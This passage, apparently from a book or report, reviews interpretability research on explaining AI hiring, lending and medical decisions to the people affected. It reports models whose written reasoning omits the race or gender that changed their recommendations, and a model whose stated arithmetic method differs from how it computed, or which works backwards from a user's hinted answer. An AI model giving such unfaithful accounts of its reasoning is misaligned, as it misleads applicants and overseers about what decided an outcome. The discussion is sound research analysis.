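| None | 0.12 | 2.12 | – |
| "he", "his" | 0.62 | 0.48 | −1.64 |
| "RN", "nurse" | 0.04 | 3.22 | +1.10 |

Removing the pronoun feature changes the model's answer from "professor" to "nurse". Removing the nursing feature makes the mistake worse, so the model did count his qualification toward "nurse". The agency should repeat the search on his biography, covering all the features and not just the 67 in the published circuit. It could use the fast estimates to find likely candidates, then confirm each by rerunning the model.

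*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* uses less computation to apply results from a whole dataset to an individual case. It fits one coefficient per feature across all the examples, then scores a feature on a single text by multiplying the size of its coefficient by the size of its activation. In one example, it uses GPT-2 Small's features to predict whether a sentence is grammatical. A feature for words ending in "-self" has the largest coefficient, 12.3. Its average activation on "He said that himself was hungry" is 0.169, so its score is about 2.1. On a sentence where the feature is inactive, its score is zero, even though its coefficient is the largest for the dataset.

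This score would be a poor basis for a letter to the nurse. It ignores plus and minus signs, so the features for "he" and "RN" could both score highly on his biography, and he could not tell that they pushed in opposite directions. The coefficients also come from a statistical fit rather than from interventions, and the paper warns against reading them as exact causal effects.

### What he could be told

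From the published results alone, the agency could truthfully write:

The developers trained this system only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Its answers depend heavily on words that indicate gender. In tests, it classified about three out of four male nurses as professors.

A misclassified male nurse would learn that the classifier often gets male nurses wrong, but not whether gender decided his own case. He might have been misclassified because he teaches at a nursing school and his biography lists many publications. After the researchers removed the 55 features, the classifier still misclassified between 7 and 24 per cent of male nurses.

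If the agency had run the calculation on his biography and found the invented numbers above, it could add:

In your biography, a feature that responds to "he" and "his" raised the score for "professor". When we switched it off and changed nothing else, the system classified you as a nurse. A feature that responds to "RN" and "nurse" lowered the score for "professor", but not by enough to change the result. Other parts of the calculation also contributed, and we have no description of them.

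He can follow this without knowing anything about neural networks, and can find the words in his own biography. The agency could easily run a second check by changing "he" to "she" throughout the text. If the answer then became "nurse", the agency could state in the letter that the pronouns themselves, and not just the feature, made the difference.

He knows he is a nurse, so he needs no experiment to show that the classification is wrong. He can't get an acknowledgement from the measurements that his gender should not have counted. Someone at the agency has to write it and move him to the list for hospital jobs.

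## Hiring recommendations and what the model encodes about the candidate

The biography classifier could output only "professor" or "nurse". Recruitment platforms also screen résumés with general-purpose language models, which can write out reasons for their recommendations. An employer could send that text to a rejected candidate who asks for an explanation.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the text mentions race or gender in cases where they changed the recommendation. They also altered what the models represent internally about both. (Marks led the biography experiment too.)

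### Interview rates under realistic conditions

Karvonen and Marks took about 110 real résumés from information technology workers and made four versions of each, changing only the name and pronouns so that the candidate appeared to be a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. They then asked a language model whether the employer should interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions meant to prevent bias.

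With a short, generic prompt, four models that anyone can download had average race gaps of under 2 percentage points. Adding details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, increased gaps in interview rates to as much as 12 points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had race gaps of 6 to 9 points. Company descriptions from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so they were probably not the cause.

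Small changes to the prompt could also hide a gap. The race gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write brief reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. A bias test therefore has to use the employer's own prompt, and an employer would mislead a candidate by citing a standard test as proof that race doesn't affect the model's recommendations.

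### Tests of newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar name test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one Black-associated and the other White-associated. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured White-associated names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender.

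This is encouraging, but the prompt resembled the generic one that Karvonen and Marks started with. It gave the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date, and did not describe the company's culture or tell the model to be selective. The models also answered in one word. A gap might still appear in GPT-5.4-mini under more realistic conditions.

The direction of the bias can also vary. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how well a job suited a candidate whose gender or race the prompt stated outright. Job advertisements with competitive wording and titles lowered the scores for women, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered them for non-White candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the employer frames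 the task and words the job description.

An average gap also reveals little about one candidate. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, changing the name changed the answer in 1,396 pairs, and 443 of those changes favoured the Black-associated name, against the general trend. Every model they tested from 2024 onwards, including GPT-5.4-mini, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs, or about 2 per cent. So the name may have decided a candidate's result even in a model with no average gap. But two names associated with the same group might also get different answers, so a single changed answer does not establish that race was responsible.

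### Reasons that leave out the name

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Karvonen and Marks searched chains of thought for keywords, and used GPT-4o to review them, in conditions where the interview rates showed a clear bias. They found none that mentioned race or gender.

In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering, recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its recommendation changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never acknowledged either one.

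In one example, the same résumé appears under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It describes about 20 years of technical work, mostly in government and the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. For Williams, the model wrote that her experience was government-focused but her core skills were transferable, and it recommended an interview. For Baker, it wrote that his government background, dated résumé format and lack of experience at a modern technology company might keep him out of the top tier, and it recommended rejecting him.

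If the employer sent Baker this text, each statement about his résumé might be accurate, but the text as a whole would mislead him. He would conclude that he needed a better layout or a few years in private industry. The same résumé succeeded under another name without either. The employer could truthfully write:

The model recommended against interviewing you and cited your government background and the format of your résumé. We then ran the same résumé under the name Tamika Williams, with female pronouns. The model raised the same two concerns but recommended an interview. Neither response mentioned race or gender.

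Baker still couldn't tell whether race or gender made the difference, because both changed. The employer would also need to run the résumé with a Black man's name and with a White woman's name. It should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* looks for the same kind of omission in seven models, using a larger version of the same résumé set. It treats a factor as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it as a justification in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. It finds unmentioned race and gender effects of about 3 to 5 percentage points, again in favour of Black and female candidates. In many other tests, the reasoning cited race or gender too often for the factor to count as unmentioned. So models don't always leave these factors out, and the result of zero out of 63 comes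 from one model under one prompt.

In the paper's loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 receives two versions of an application with identical finances, one of which includes an extra sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejects one version, and its stated reason is the applicant's debt relative to income. It approves the other, with the stated reason that good credit outweighs the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. A refused borrower who received this reasoning might work to reduce her debts without learning that the model had approved an application with the same debts.

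Reading the model's features might reveal what its text omits. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks estimated how strongly sparse autoencoder features affected the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more race- or gender-related features among the influential ones seemed to show larger race or gender gaps when later tested in realistic settings. When a model wrote out its reasoning first, the researchers found such features more easily by tracing effects on its later layers than on its final output. They drew no firm conclusions because they had few models and could have run the analysis in many ways.

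### Setting race and gender to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's main internal experiment uses directions instead of sparse autoencoder features. To find a direction for race, they ran a model on short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, some about Black people and some about White people. For each layer, they averaged the internal states for each group, subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by how much that entry usually varies, and scaled the result to length one. The result is that layer's direction u. They found a direction for gender the same way.

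The next step is to find the neutral point. If r₁ and r₂ are the average states for the two groups, their positions along the direction are r₁·u and r₂·u, and the midpoint is:

b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

When the model reads a résumé, the researchers move each internal state x along the direction until its position is exactly b:

new x = x − (x·u − b) u

In an invented example where each state has two numbers, the group averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1), and both entries vary equally, so the direction u is (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 6.4 and 1.4 along u, so the midpoint is 3.9. A candidate's state of (4, 2) lies at 4.4, which is 0.5 past the midpoint. Subtracting 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) gives (3.6, 1.7), which lies at 3.9.

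The researchers made this change for both race and gender, at every word and in every layer. Afterwards, all candidates had the same position along the two directions, whatever their names. In early trials they set the positions to zero, but the two Gemma-3 models could then no longer give valid answers. Zero can be an unusual value for a model whose positions are normally far from it.

The intervention typically reduced bias to under 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5 points when averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. For individual instructions, the remaining gaps were sometimes larger, including one of 5.4 points between men and women. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

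This table gives the percentage of candidates the models recommended for interview in the Meta setting, averaged over the four instructions in the published results:

| Model | White names, before | Black names, before | White names, after | Black names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
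| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.7 |

The race gap nearly closed in all four models, but in different ways. In Mistral, the rate for Black names fell to the rate for White names. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose well above where either had been. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in overall rates mainly to correcting bias. That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B, because the intervention also raised the rate for Black names, which the model had already favoured.

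### What this adds to changing the name

Suppose Gemma-3 12B rejects a White candidate, then accepts him once an engineer sets the model's race and gender directions to the midpoint. The employer still couldn't tell him that his race or gender caused the rejection, because the intervention also made this model more likely to accept any candidate, which might be enough to explain the change.

As with Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage applications, changing the name is a better test for an individual because it leaves the model unchanged. An auditor should try several names from each group, because a model may respond to something about a particular name other than the group it suggests.

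When the name on a candidate's application can be changed to test its effect, the internal method adds little to the explanation. It mainly benefits later candidates, because it can reduce the bias without anyone having to find a prompt that works. The engineer also learns that the name's effect passes largely through the two directions.

The internal method is more useful when no clean swap exists. An employer may remove names before screening, but other details can still suggest a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added one line about membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a college where most students are White (Georgetown or Emory). In the Meta setting, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by about 7.6 percentage points. The other two models favoured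 them by less than 3 points.

Replacing Georgetown with Howard changes more than the candidate's implied race. The researchers chose colleges of similar standing in the same regions, but a college also suggests other things, including prestige and academic focus. A changed answer would show that the college mattered, but not why.

After the researchers set the directions to their midpoints, the gaps shrank to between 0.3 and 2.1 points. In Gemma-3 12B and Mistral, the remaining gap favoured Georgetown and Emory. The directions came from separate invented scenarios, so they were not fitted to these colleges. Karvonen and Marks call this their strongest evidence that the models were inferring race, but accept that they can't isolate race as the only cause. The directions might also encode other things that tend to differ between texts about Black and White people, such as signs of social class.

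To apply the test to one candidate, an auditor could run both colleges with and without the intervention. These are invented leads of "yes" over "no" for a Georgetown graduate:

| College on the résumé | Unaltered model | Directions at midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Howard | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The intervention raises both leads, so his move from "no" to "yes" isn't evidence about race by itself. But the gap between the colleges falls from 0.70 to 0.05. The employer could tell him:

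The model recommended against interviewing you. It would have recommended an interview if your résumé had listed Howard instead of Georgetown. That difference almost disappeared when we neutralised internal signals associated with race and gender.

The test supports only a claim about how the model treated the college. The employer should not say that the model rejected the candidate because he is White, since the anonymised résumé doesn't state his race and a Black graduate of Georgetown would have received the same answer. Before attributing the difference to race alone, the auditor should repeat the test with only the race direction set to its midpoint.

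### The same race signal on a different form

This test works only if the direction found in one kind of text still represents race in another. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports that a change of layout can be enough to prevent this.

One study tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on short profiles of university applicants. Each profile gave the applicant's name, grade average, number of clubs and number of recommendation letters. In one test, Gemma admitted 62 per cent of applicants with White names and about 50 per cent of those with Black names. Adding the sentence "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" increased the inequality.

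Instead of a single direction, Nguyen and Tan looked for a subspace, a set of many directions considered together. For Gemma they used 500 dimensions out of 2,048. They took two profiles, a target and a source, and replaced the part of the target's internal state that lay inside the subspace:

new state = (target's state outside the subspace) + (source's state inside it)

They trained the subspace so that this replacement would give the same answer as putting the source's name on the target's profile. On admissions, it matched the real name change up to 85 per cent of the time, where guessing would score about 50. So for one applicant whose name is known, the subspace only approximates what the university could test directly by changing the name on the profile.

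To reduce bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's values inside the subspace with the average over all races. To measure the result, they compared the model's yes-or-no answers to four versions of each profile, one for each race. The bias score is the standard deviation of the four answers, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It runs from 0, when race never changes an answer, to 50, when every profile succeeds for two races and fails for the other two. Gemma's original score of 13.54 on admissions implies that race changed the answer for roughly three profiles in ten.

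The table gives the results for Gemma when the researchers used the subspace learned from admissions in other settings:

| Setting | Score before | Score after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, same form | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.5 |

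The subspace worked fairly well on hiring, but on the bulleted list the score fell mainly because Gemma rejected nearly everyone. Its acceptance rate dropped from 44.25 to 3.75 per cent for White applicants and from 37.25 to 5.25 per cent for Black applicants. When the profile stated race outright, averaging the model's whole internal state reduced the score almost as much as averaging the race subspace, so the improvement wasn't specific to race. Llama's results transferred even less well.

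A university that used the bulleted form could easily mislead a rejected applicant into thinking race had not mattered by writing, "We removed race from the model's calculation and it still rejected you." After that intervention, the model rejected almost every applicant, including many it had previously accepted, so a second rejection would not show whether race had mattered. The university would first have to check that the altered model still made sensible decisions on the university's own form. Otherwise, it could truthfully tell her only what happened when it changed her name.

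Karvonen and Marks had much better results than Nguyen and Tan when they moved from invented scenarios to real résumés, a test they chose partly because of Nguyen and Tan's findings. Their models had 12 to 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan's had two and three billion. They also intervened at every word in every layer, while Nguyen and Tan changed one layer at the last word. Either difference might explain the better transfer, but neither study tests which one does.

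### A direction for competence

Employers reject people for seeming unqualified more often than they mention race. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction that tracks how competent a person appears to be. They wrote one set of sentences in the style of "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and another in the style of "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The difference between the average internal states for the two sets is the competence direction, e. (The paper's word is "expertise".) A person's competence score is the position along that direction of the state x at the last word:

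score = x · e / (length of e)

In the first experiment, the researchers gave three models work-related questions written by GPT-5, and added a few words about an imaginary user, such as "I'm a woman". These words changed the competence score. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the score was higher for users described as White or Black than for those described as Hispanic or Asian. The reading level of the answers varied with income, but hardly varied with race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of a model's outputs can miss its internal associations. However, reading level is a narrow measure, and the answers may have differed in other ways.

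The second experiment used 111 of the information technology résumés that Karvonen and Marks used, each tested with four names. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. For Gemma-2-2B, they ranged from 46.85 to 50.45 per cent. With 111 résumés per group, each rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, so this comparison could miss a gap of several points.

The paper's main text states that the internal signals also differed between demographic groups in the hiring task, but its appendix reports no significant difference in the competence scores. For Gemma-2-2B, those scores ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The evidence that competence scores vary with demographics therefore comes from the questions, not the hiring task, so it would be misleading to tell a rejected woman that the hiring model scored her as less competent because of her gender.

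The researchers also tested whether the direction can change decisions. They added a multiple of e to the internal state, or subtracted one, and counted how often each model answered "yes":

| Model | Direction raised | Unchanged | Direction lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The direction can clearly affect hiring recommendations, at least when someone pushes the model's state far enough along it. The researchers settled on multiples of 5 and 10, which moved the state by several times the whole difference between the expert and novice sentences. Candidates differ far less in ordinary use. In Gemma-2-2B, the average competence score was 35.07 for accepted candidates and 34.84 for rejected ones. As with the exaggerated race signal in the mortgage study, the effect of such a push doesn't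 show what decided any real candidate's result.

In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on competence than accepted ones, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.16. This is consistent with the steering result, because raising the direction can make "yes" more likely while other parts of the calculation determine which résumés fail. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on attributes such as adaptability and teamwork. But the model rejected only 21 of the 444 versions, and those 21 may have come from as few as six résumés, so there is little data to support either the reversal or that explanation.

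The label "competence" is also uncertain. The researchers built similar directions for leadership, creativity, motivation and other qualities, and most of them were close to the competence direction. In Gemma-2-2B, accepted candidates scored higher on nearly all of them, including one for "diversity". An employer who told a candidate that she was marked down for low competence could perhaps have used the same evidence to tell her it was for low creativity.

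If Llama-3-8B had rejected her, the employer could truthfully write:

The model recommended against hiring you. It has an internal signal that is stronger when people describe themselves as experts, and artificially lowering that signal makes the model reject more candidates. We have not shown that this signal caused your rejection. In our tests, the signal was slightly stronger for rejected candidates than for accepted ones.

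She would get no useful advice from this letter. The employer could test whether her qualifications mattered by adding a relevant certificate or another year of experience to her résumé and running the model again. If the employer instead told her that the model had rated her as not competent enough, she might spend a year on training to fix a problem that did not show up in the measurements.

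## A patient's case traced from symptoms to answer

Karvonen and Marks could change a hiring recommendation by moving a model's internal states along two directions, but this did not reveal the steps between the résumé and the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced some of the steps from a pregnant patient's symptoms to a model's answer. They work at Anthropic and studied one of its small commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024.

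The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and blood tests show slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. It answers "visual disturbances". Its other likely answer is proteinuria (protein in the urine).

Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure and can damage the liver and kidneys. The prompt never mentions pre-eclampsia, but features that respond to the word in other texts were active, along with features for its symptoms.

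In the researchers' diagram, features for pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests all contribute to the pre-eclampsia features. Pregnancy contributes by far the most, followed by blood pressure. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts are also active. The pre-eclampsia features then contribute to features for further signs of the condition, including the two likely answers.

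### How the researchers built the graph

The diagram is a simplified attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one. Each graph traces one piece of output, usually a word or part of a word, so it does not cover any explanation the model writes afterwards.

Neurons are hard to read, so the researchers trained a transcoder to stand in for them. A transcoder receives the same input as a layer's neurons and is trained to reproduce their output, using only a few of its features at a time. It therefore imitates a step in the calculation, while a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's internal state at one point. The researchers used a cross-layer version, in which each feature takes input from the state at one layer and can add to the neurons' output at that layer and all later ones. This makes graphs shorter, because a pattern that the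 model strengthens over several layers can appear as a single feature. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 are active at each word or part of a word.

The attention heads stay in place. The researchers record how much each position drew from earlier positions on this prompt, and hold those attention weights fixed. They also fix the amounts by which the model rescales its states. After these changes, the effect of one feature on a later one is a simple multiplication:

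link from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight combines all the direct routes by which the output of feature s can reach feature t, including routes through attention heads. It holds only for this prompt. Feature t becomes active if its incoming links add up to more than a threshold. In this invented example, the threshold for a pre-eclampsia feature is 2.5:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Link |
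|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| High blood pressure | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Abnormal liver tests | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Headache | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Remainder | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 4.1 |

Without the blood pressure link, the total would be 2.9 and the feature would still be active, though more weakly. Without the pregnancy link, the total would be 2.1 and the feature would be inactive. A fact can therefore have a large link without deciding whether the feature is active.

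Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. It correctly chose B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)" and left out how the model had picked 1945. If a lender's prompt ended with the options "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse", a graph of the answer might likewise leave out how the model had chosen between them.

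The transcoder's features do not reproduce the neurons' output exactly, so the researchers add back the difference as a remainder. This makes the substitute's output match the original model's exactly on this prompt, but because the researchers build the match in, it is not evidence that the graph is right. A remainder has links going out but none coming in, so the trace stops there. In one test, the researchers scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for password-stealing software, and the model refused it. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was remainder, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. A badly scanned loan file could cause the same problem.

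Without the remainder, the substitute often gives a different answer from the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on a small research model with 18 layers, using words that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The substitute's most likely next word matched the original's in about half the cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they report a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with about 11.5 per cent for the small model. A perfect copy would have an error of zero.

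Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore plus and minus signs and divide each link by the total coming into the same feature, which gives each source a share. In the example above, pregnancy's share of the pre-eclampsia feature is 2.0/4.1, or about 0.49. Suppose pre-eclampsia has a share of 0.6 in a feature for vision problems, which in turn has a share of 0.5 in the answer. The path from pregnancy to the answer then has a strength of 0.49 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.15. A feature's influence is the combined strength of all its paths to the output. If A is a table of all the shares, the influences are:

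B = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A contains the single links, A² the paths with two links, A³ the paths with three, and so on.

The standard settings keep the features responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the links responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves one feature in ten and one link in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 95 per cent for the links. Lindsey and colleagues also marked some features of interest so that pruning would not remove them. A feature with little influence, such as one for the patient's mild headache, might therefore appear in one version of her graph but not in another.

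A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. The researchers label the features and group related ones by hand. "Pre-eclampsia" in the diagram is one of these groups. The researchers tried several ways of grouping features automatically, but none worked in every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) works on automating this interpretation, while *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to turn a graph into a circuit.

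### Suppressing the pre-eclampsia features

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. The features for associated symptoms became inactive, and the model's most likely suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of biliary disorders. The features for those disorders were already active before the change.

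The experiment is good evidence that the pre-eclampsia features influenced the answer. The researchers chose their labels and groups before running it, so they could not adjust them to fit the result. The new question also makes medical sense, which would be less likely if the intervention had simply damaged the model.

However, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is a stronger change than removing them. No real patient would produce such a state, just as no real applicant would produce the exaggerated race signal in the mortgage study.

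The way the researchers apply the change also guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph, so the researchers give most weight to effects on the model's answer. Even a change in the answer does not confirm every link, because a substitute model can imitate the original while working differently inside.

### What the patient could be told

Suppose a clinic had used the model for a real patient with these details, and Anthropic had traced her case and found the same pattern. (The clinic could not have done this itself, because Anthropic does not give customers access to the model's internal states.) The clinic could truthfully write:

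The system suggested asking whether you have had problems with your vision. Your pregnancy contributed most to features associated with pre-eclampsia, followed by your high blood pressure. Your pain, headache and liver tests contributed less. Features associated with gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When engineers strongly suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the system suggested asking about your appetite instead. Other parts of the calculation also contributed to these suggestions, and we cannot describe them all.

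Unlike the single mother who learned about attention head 10.2, this patient could use what she was told. If a nurse had written 162 when the reading was 126, the patient would know the mistake might matter. The clinic could correct the number and run the model again to see whether the question changed.

The clinic also should not tell her that her nausea had no effect on the model's answer. The researchers do not list nausea among the main inputs, but their diagram is a simplification, and nausea could have contributed through a weak link or a remainder. The letter is not a diagnosis, and a doctor has to examine her and test her urine to find out whether she has pre-eclampsia.

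Most patients could not get a letter like this if a hospital had the same success rate as Lindsey and colleagues. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even when the method works, a trained reader usually needs an hour or two to understand the overall picture, and testing it can take longer.

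Another medical example is much less clear. A 45-year-old man has had worsening fatigue and breathlessness for a month, and his ankles swell by the evening. The model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure contributed to this suggestion and received input from the features for breathlessness and swollen ankles. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also contributed, but they had only weak links to any of his symptoms. A clinic could tell him that both conditions played a part in the suggestion, but not what in his description had brought up acute coronary syndrome.

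### Where the justification comes from

A doctor reading the pregnant patient's graph might recognise her own reasoning. High blood pressure in late pregnancy suggests pre-eclampsia, and severe pre-eclampsia can affect eyesight, so she should ask about the patient's vision. She could defend each step with clinical evidence that predates the model. The graph adds only that the model's features influenced one another in a similar order.

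The size of an effect does not show whether it should count, as with gender in the biography classifier. Suppose the model had also learned to associate a lack of health insurance with a lower risk of pre-eclampsia, perhaps because doctors had missed the condition in uninsured women. The doctor would reject that link because she knows being uninsured does not protect anyone from it.

Medical knowledge can also change while the model stays the same. If new research showed that abdominal pain was not a sign of pre-eclampsia, the pain feature would contribute as before, but doctors would stop accepting that link as support for the question.

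A model can suggest a good question even if its reasoning is doubtful. Lindsey and colleagues consider chest pain an excellent thing to ask the 45-year-old man about because it helps distinguish between the two heart conditions, but they cannot tell from the graph whether the model compared the conditions. In another example, a woman develops a severe headache at the gym, and the model suggests asking about neck stiffness. Features for bleeding around the brain contributed to this answer, which makes medical sense. Features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis is not especially likely for her.

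The opposite can also happen. The links from high blood pressure to pre-eclampsia and from there to proteinuria are medically sound, but a patient can't feel protein in her urine, so a doctor should test for it rather than ask whether she has it.

For loans, there is less agreement about which links are acceptable. A chain from "temporary contract" to "unstable income" to "refuse" is as easy to follow as the medical one. But a lender and a borrower may disagree about whether a temporary contract should count against someone who has never missed a payment, and no textbook settles the question for them. (Whether a chain of this kind could be the model's motivating reason is a separate dispute.)

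### A correct sum with a false explanation

After suggesting visual disturbances, the model wrote a rationale that named pre-eclampsia and called visual disturbances a red flag, which agrees with the graph. In the same study, though, the model's explanation of how it did a simple sum did not match the graph for that sum.

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another path found the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these features produced the correct answer, 95.

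The researchers then asked the model how it got this answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process during training.

Experiments on the model supported the main outline of the graph but not every detail. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

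Feature labels are easier to check in arithmetic than almost anywhere else, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when a feature is active. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled arithmetic features from text examples alone. For instance, they labelled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5. Nobody can list every text that might activate a feature for pre-eclampsia or for an unreliable borrower, so mistakes in those labels will be harder to find.

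The model's written method is still a good way to show that 95 is correct, because anyone can follow the carrying and check the result. In Tajouri and colleagues' terms, the model gave a justification but a false explanation. Similarly, in the earlier loan example, where only a sentence about religion differed, the stated reason about debt could be accurate without having decided the result.

A model can also base its written explanation on an answer that somebody else suggested. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, by 5. They added that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's working consistently arrived at those instead.

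A doctor who adds "I think it's her gallbladder" to a prompt might get a rationale that works backwards from her suggestion in the same way. She can check this without a graph by deleting the suggestion and running the prompt again. The graph did not show why the model used the hint. The researchers suspect the cause was attention, which their method holds fixed.

### Tracing decisions about applicants

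Researchers outside Anthropic can now make graphs of models whose internal states are public, using a software library that Anthropic has released. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it through Anthropic's fellowship programme. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, report that several teams have reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models, and that users have made more than 7,000 graphs on a public website, Neuronpedia. The site has since added graphs that also trace attention (Neuronpedia, 2026), which may help with cases like the multiple-choice question.

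A limited search of arXiv preprints posted since March 2025 found no attribution graph of a loan, hiring or benefits decision. Most results were about other subjects or the tools themselves, such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training transcoders and building graphs. Someone may have published one elsewhere, and a lender could have made one without publishing it.

Someone could make one. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, which Fuentes and Mueller tested on hiring, and for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, the size that Karvonen and Marks tested. The smaller model runs on hardware anyone can use for free.

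The length of the file is a bigger obstacle. The pregnant patient's prompt has fewer than 50 words, but a résumé or loan file can have thousands, and the researchers from the five organisations list producing graphs for texts that long as an open problem.

Even a clear graph might miss something that would have helped a refused borrower. Suppose a feature for "long-standing customer" usually raises the chance of approval, but a recent change of address in her file suppressed it. The graph would normally omit that feature because it shows only active ones. To find it, the lender would have to compare her file with a similar approved file and look for features active only in the approved one.

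## Different circuits that fit the same output

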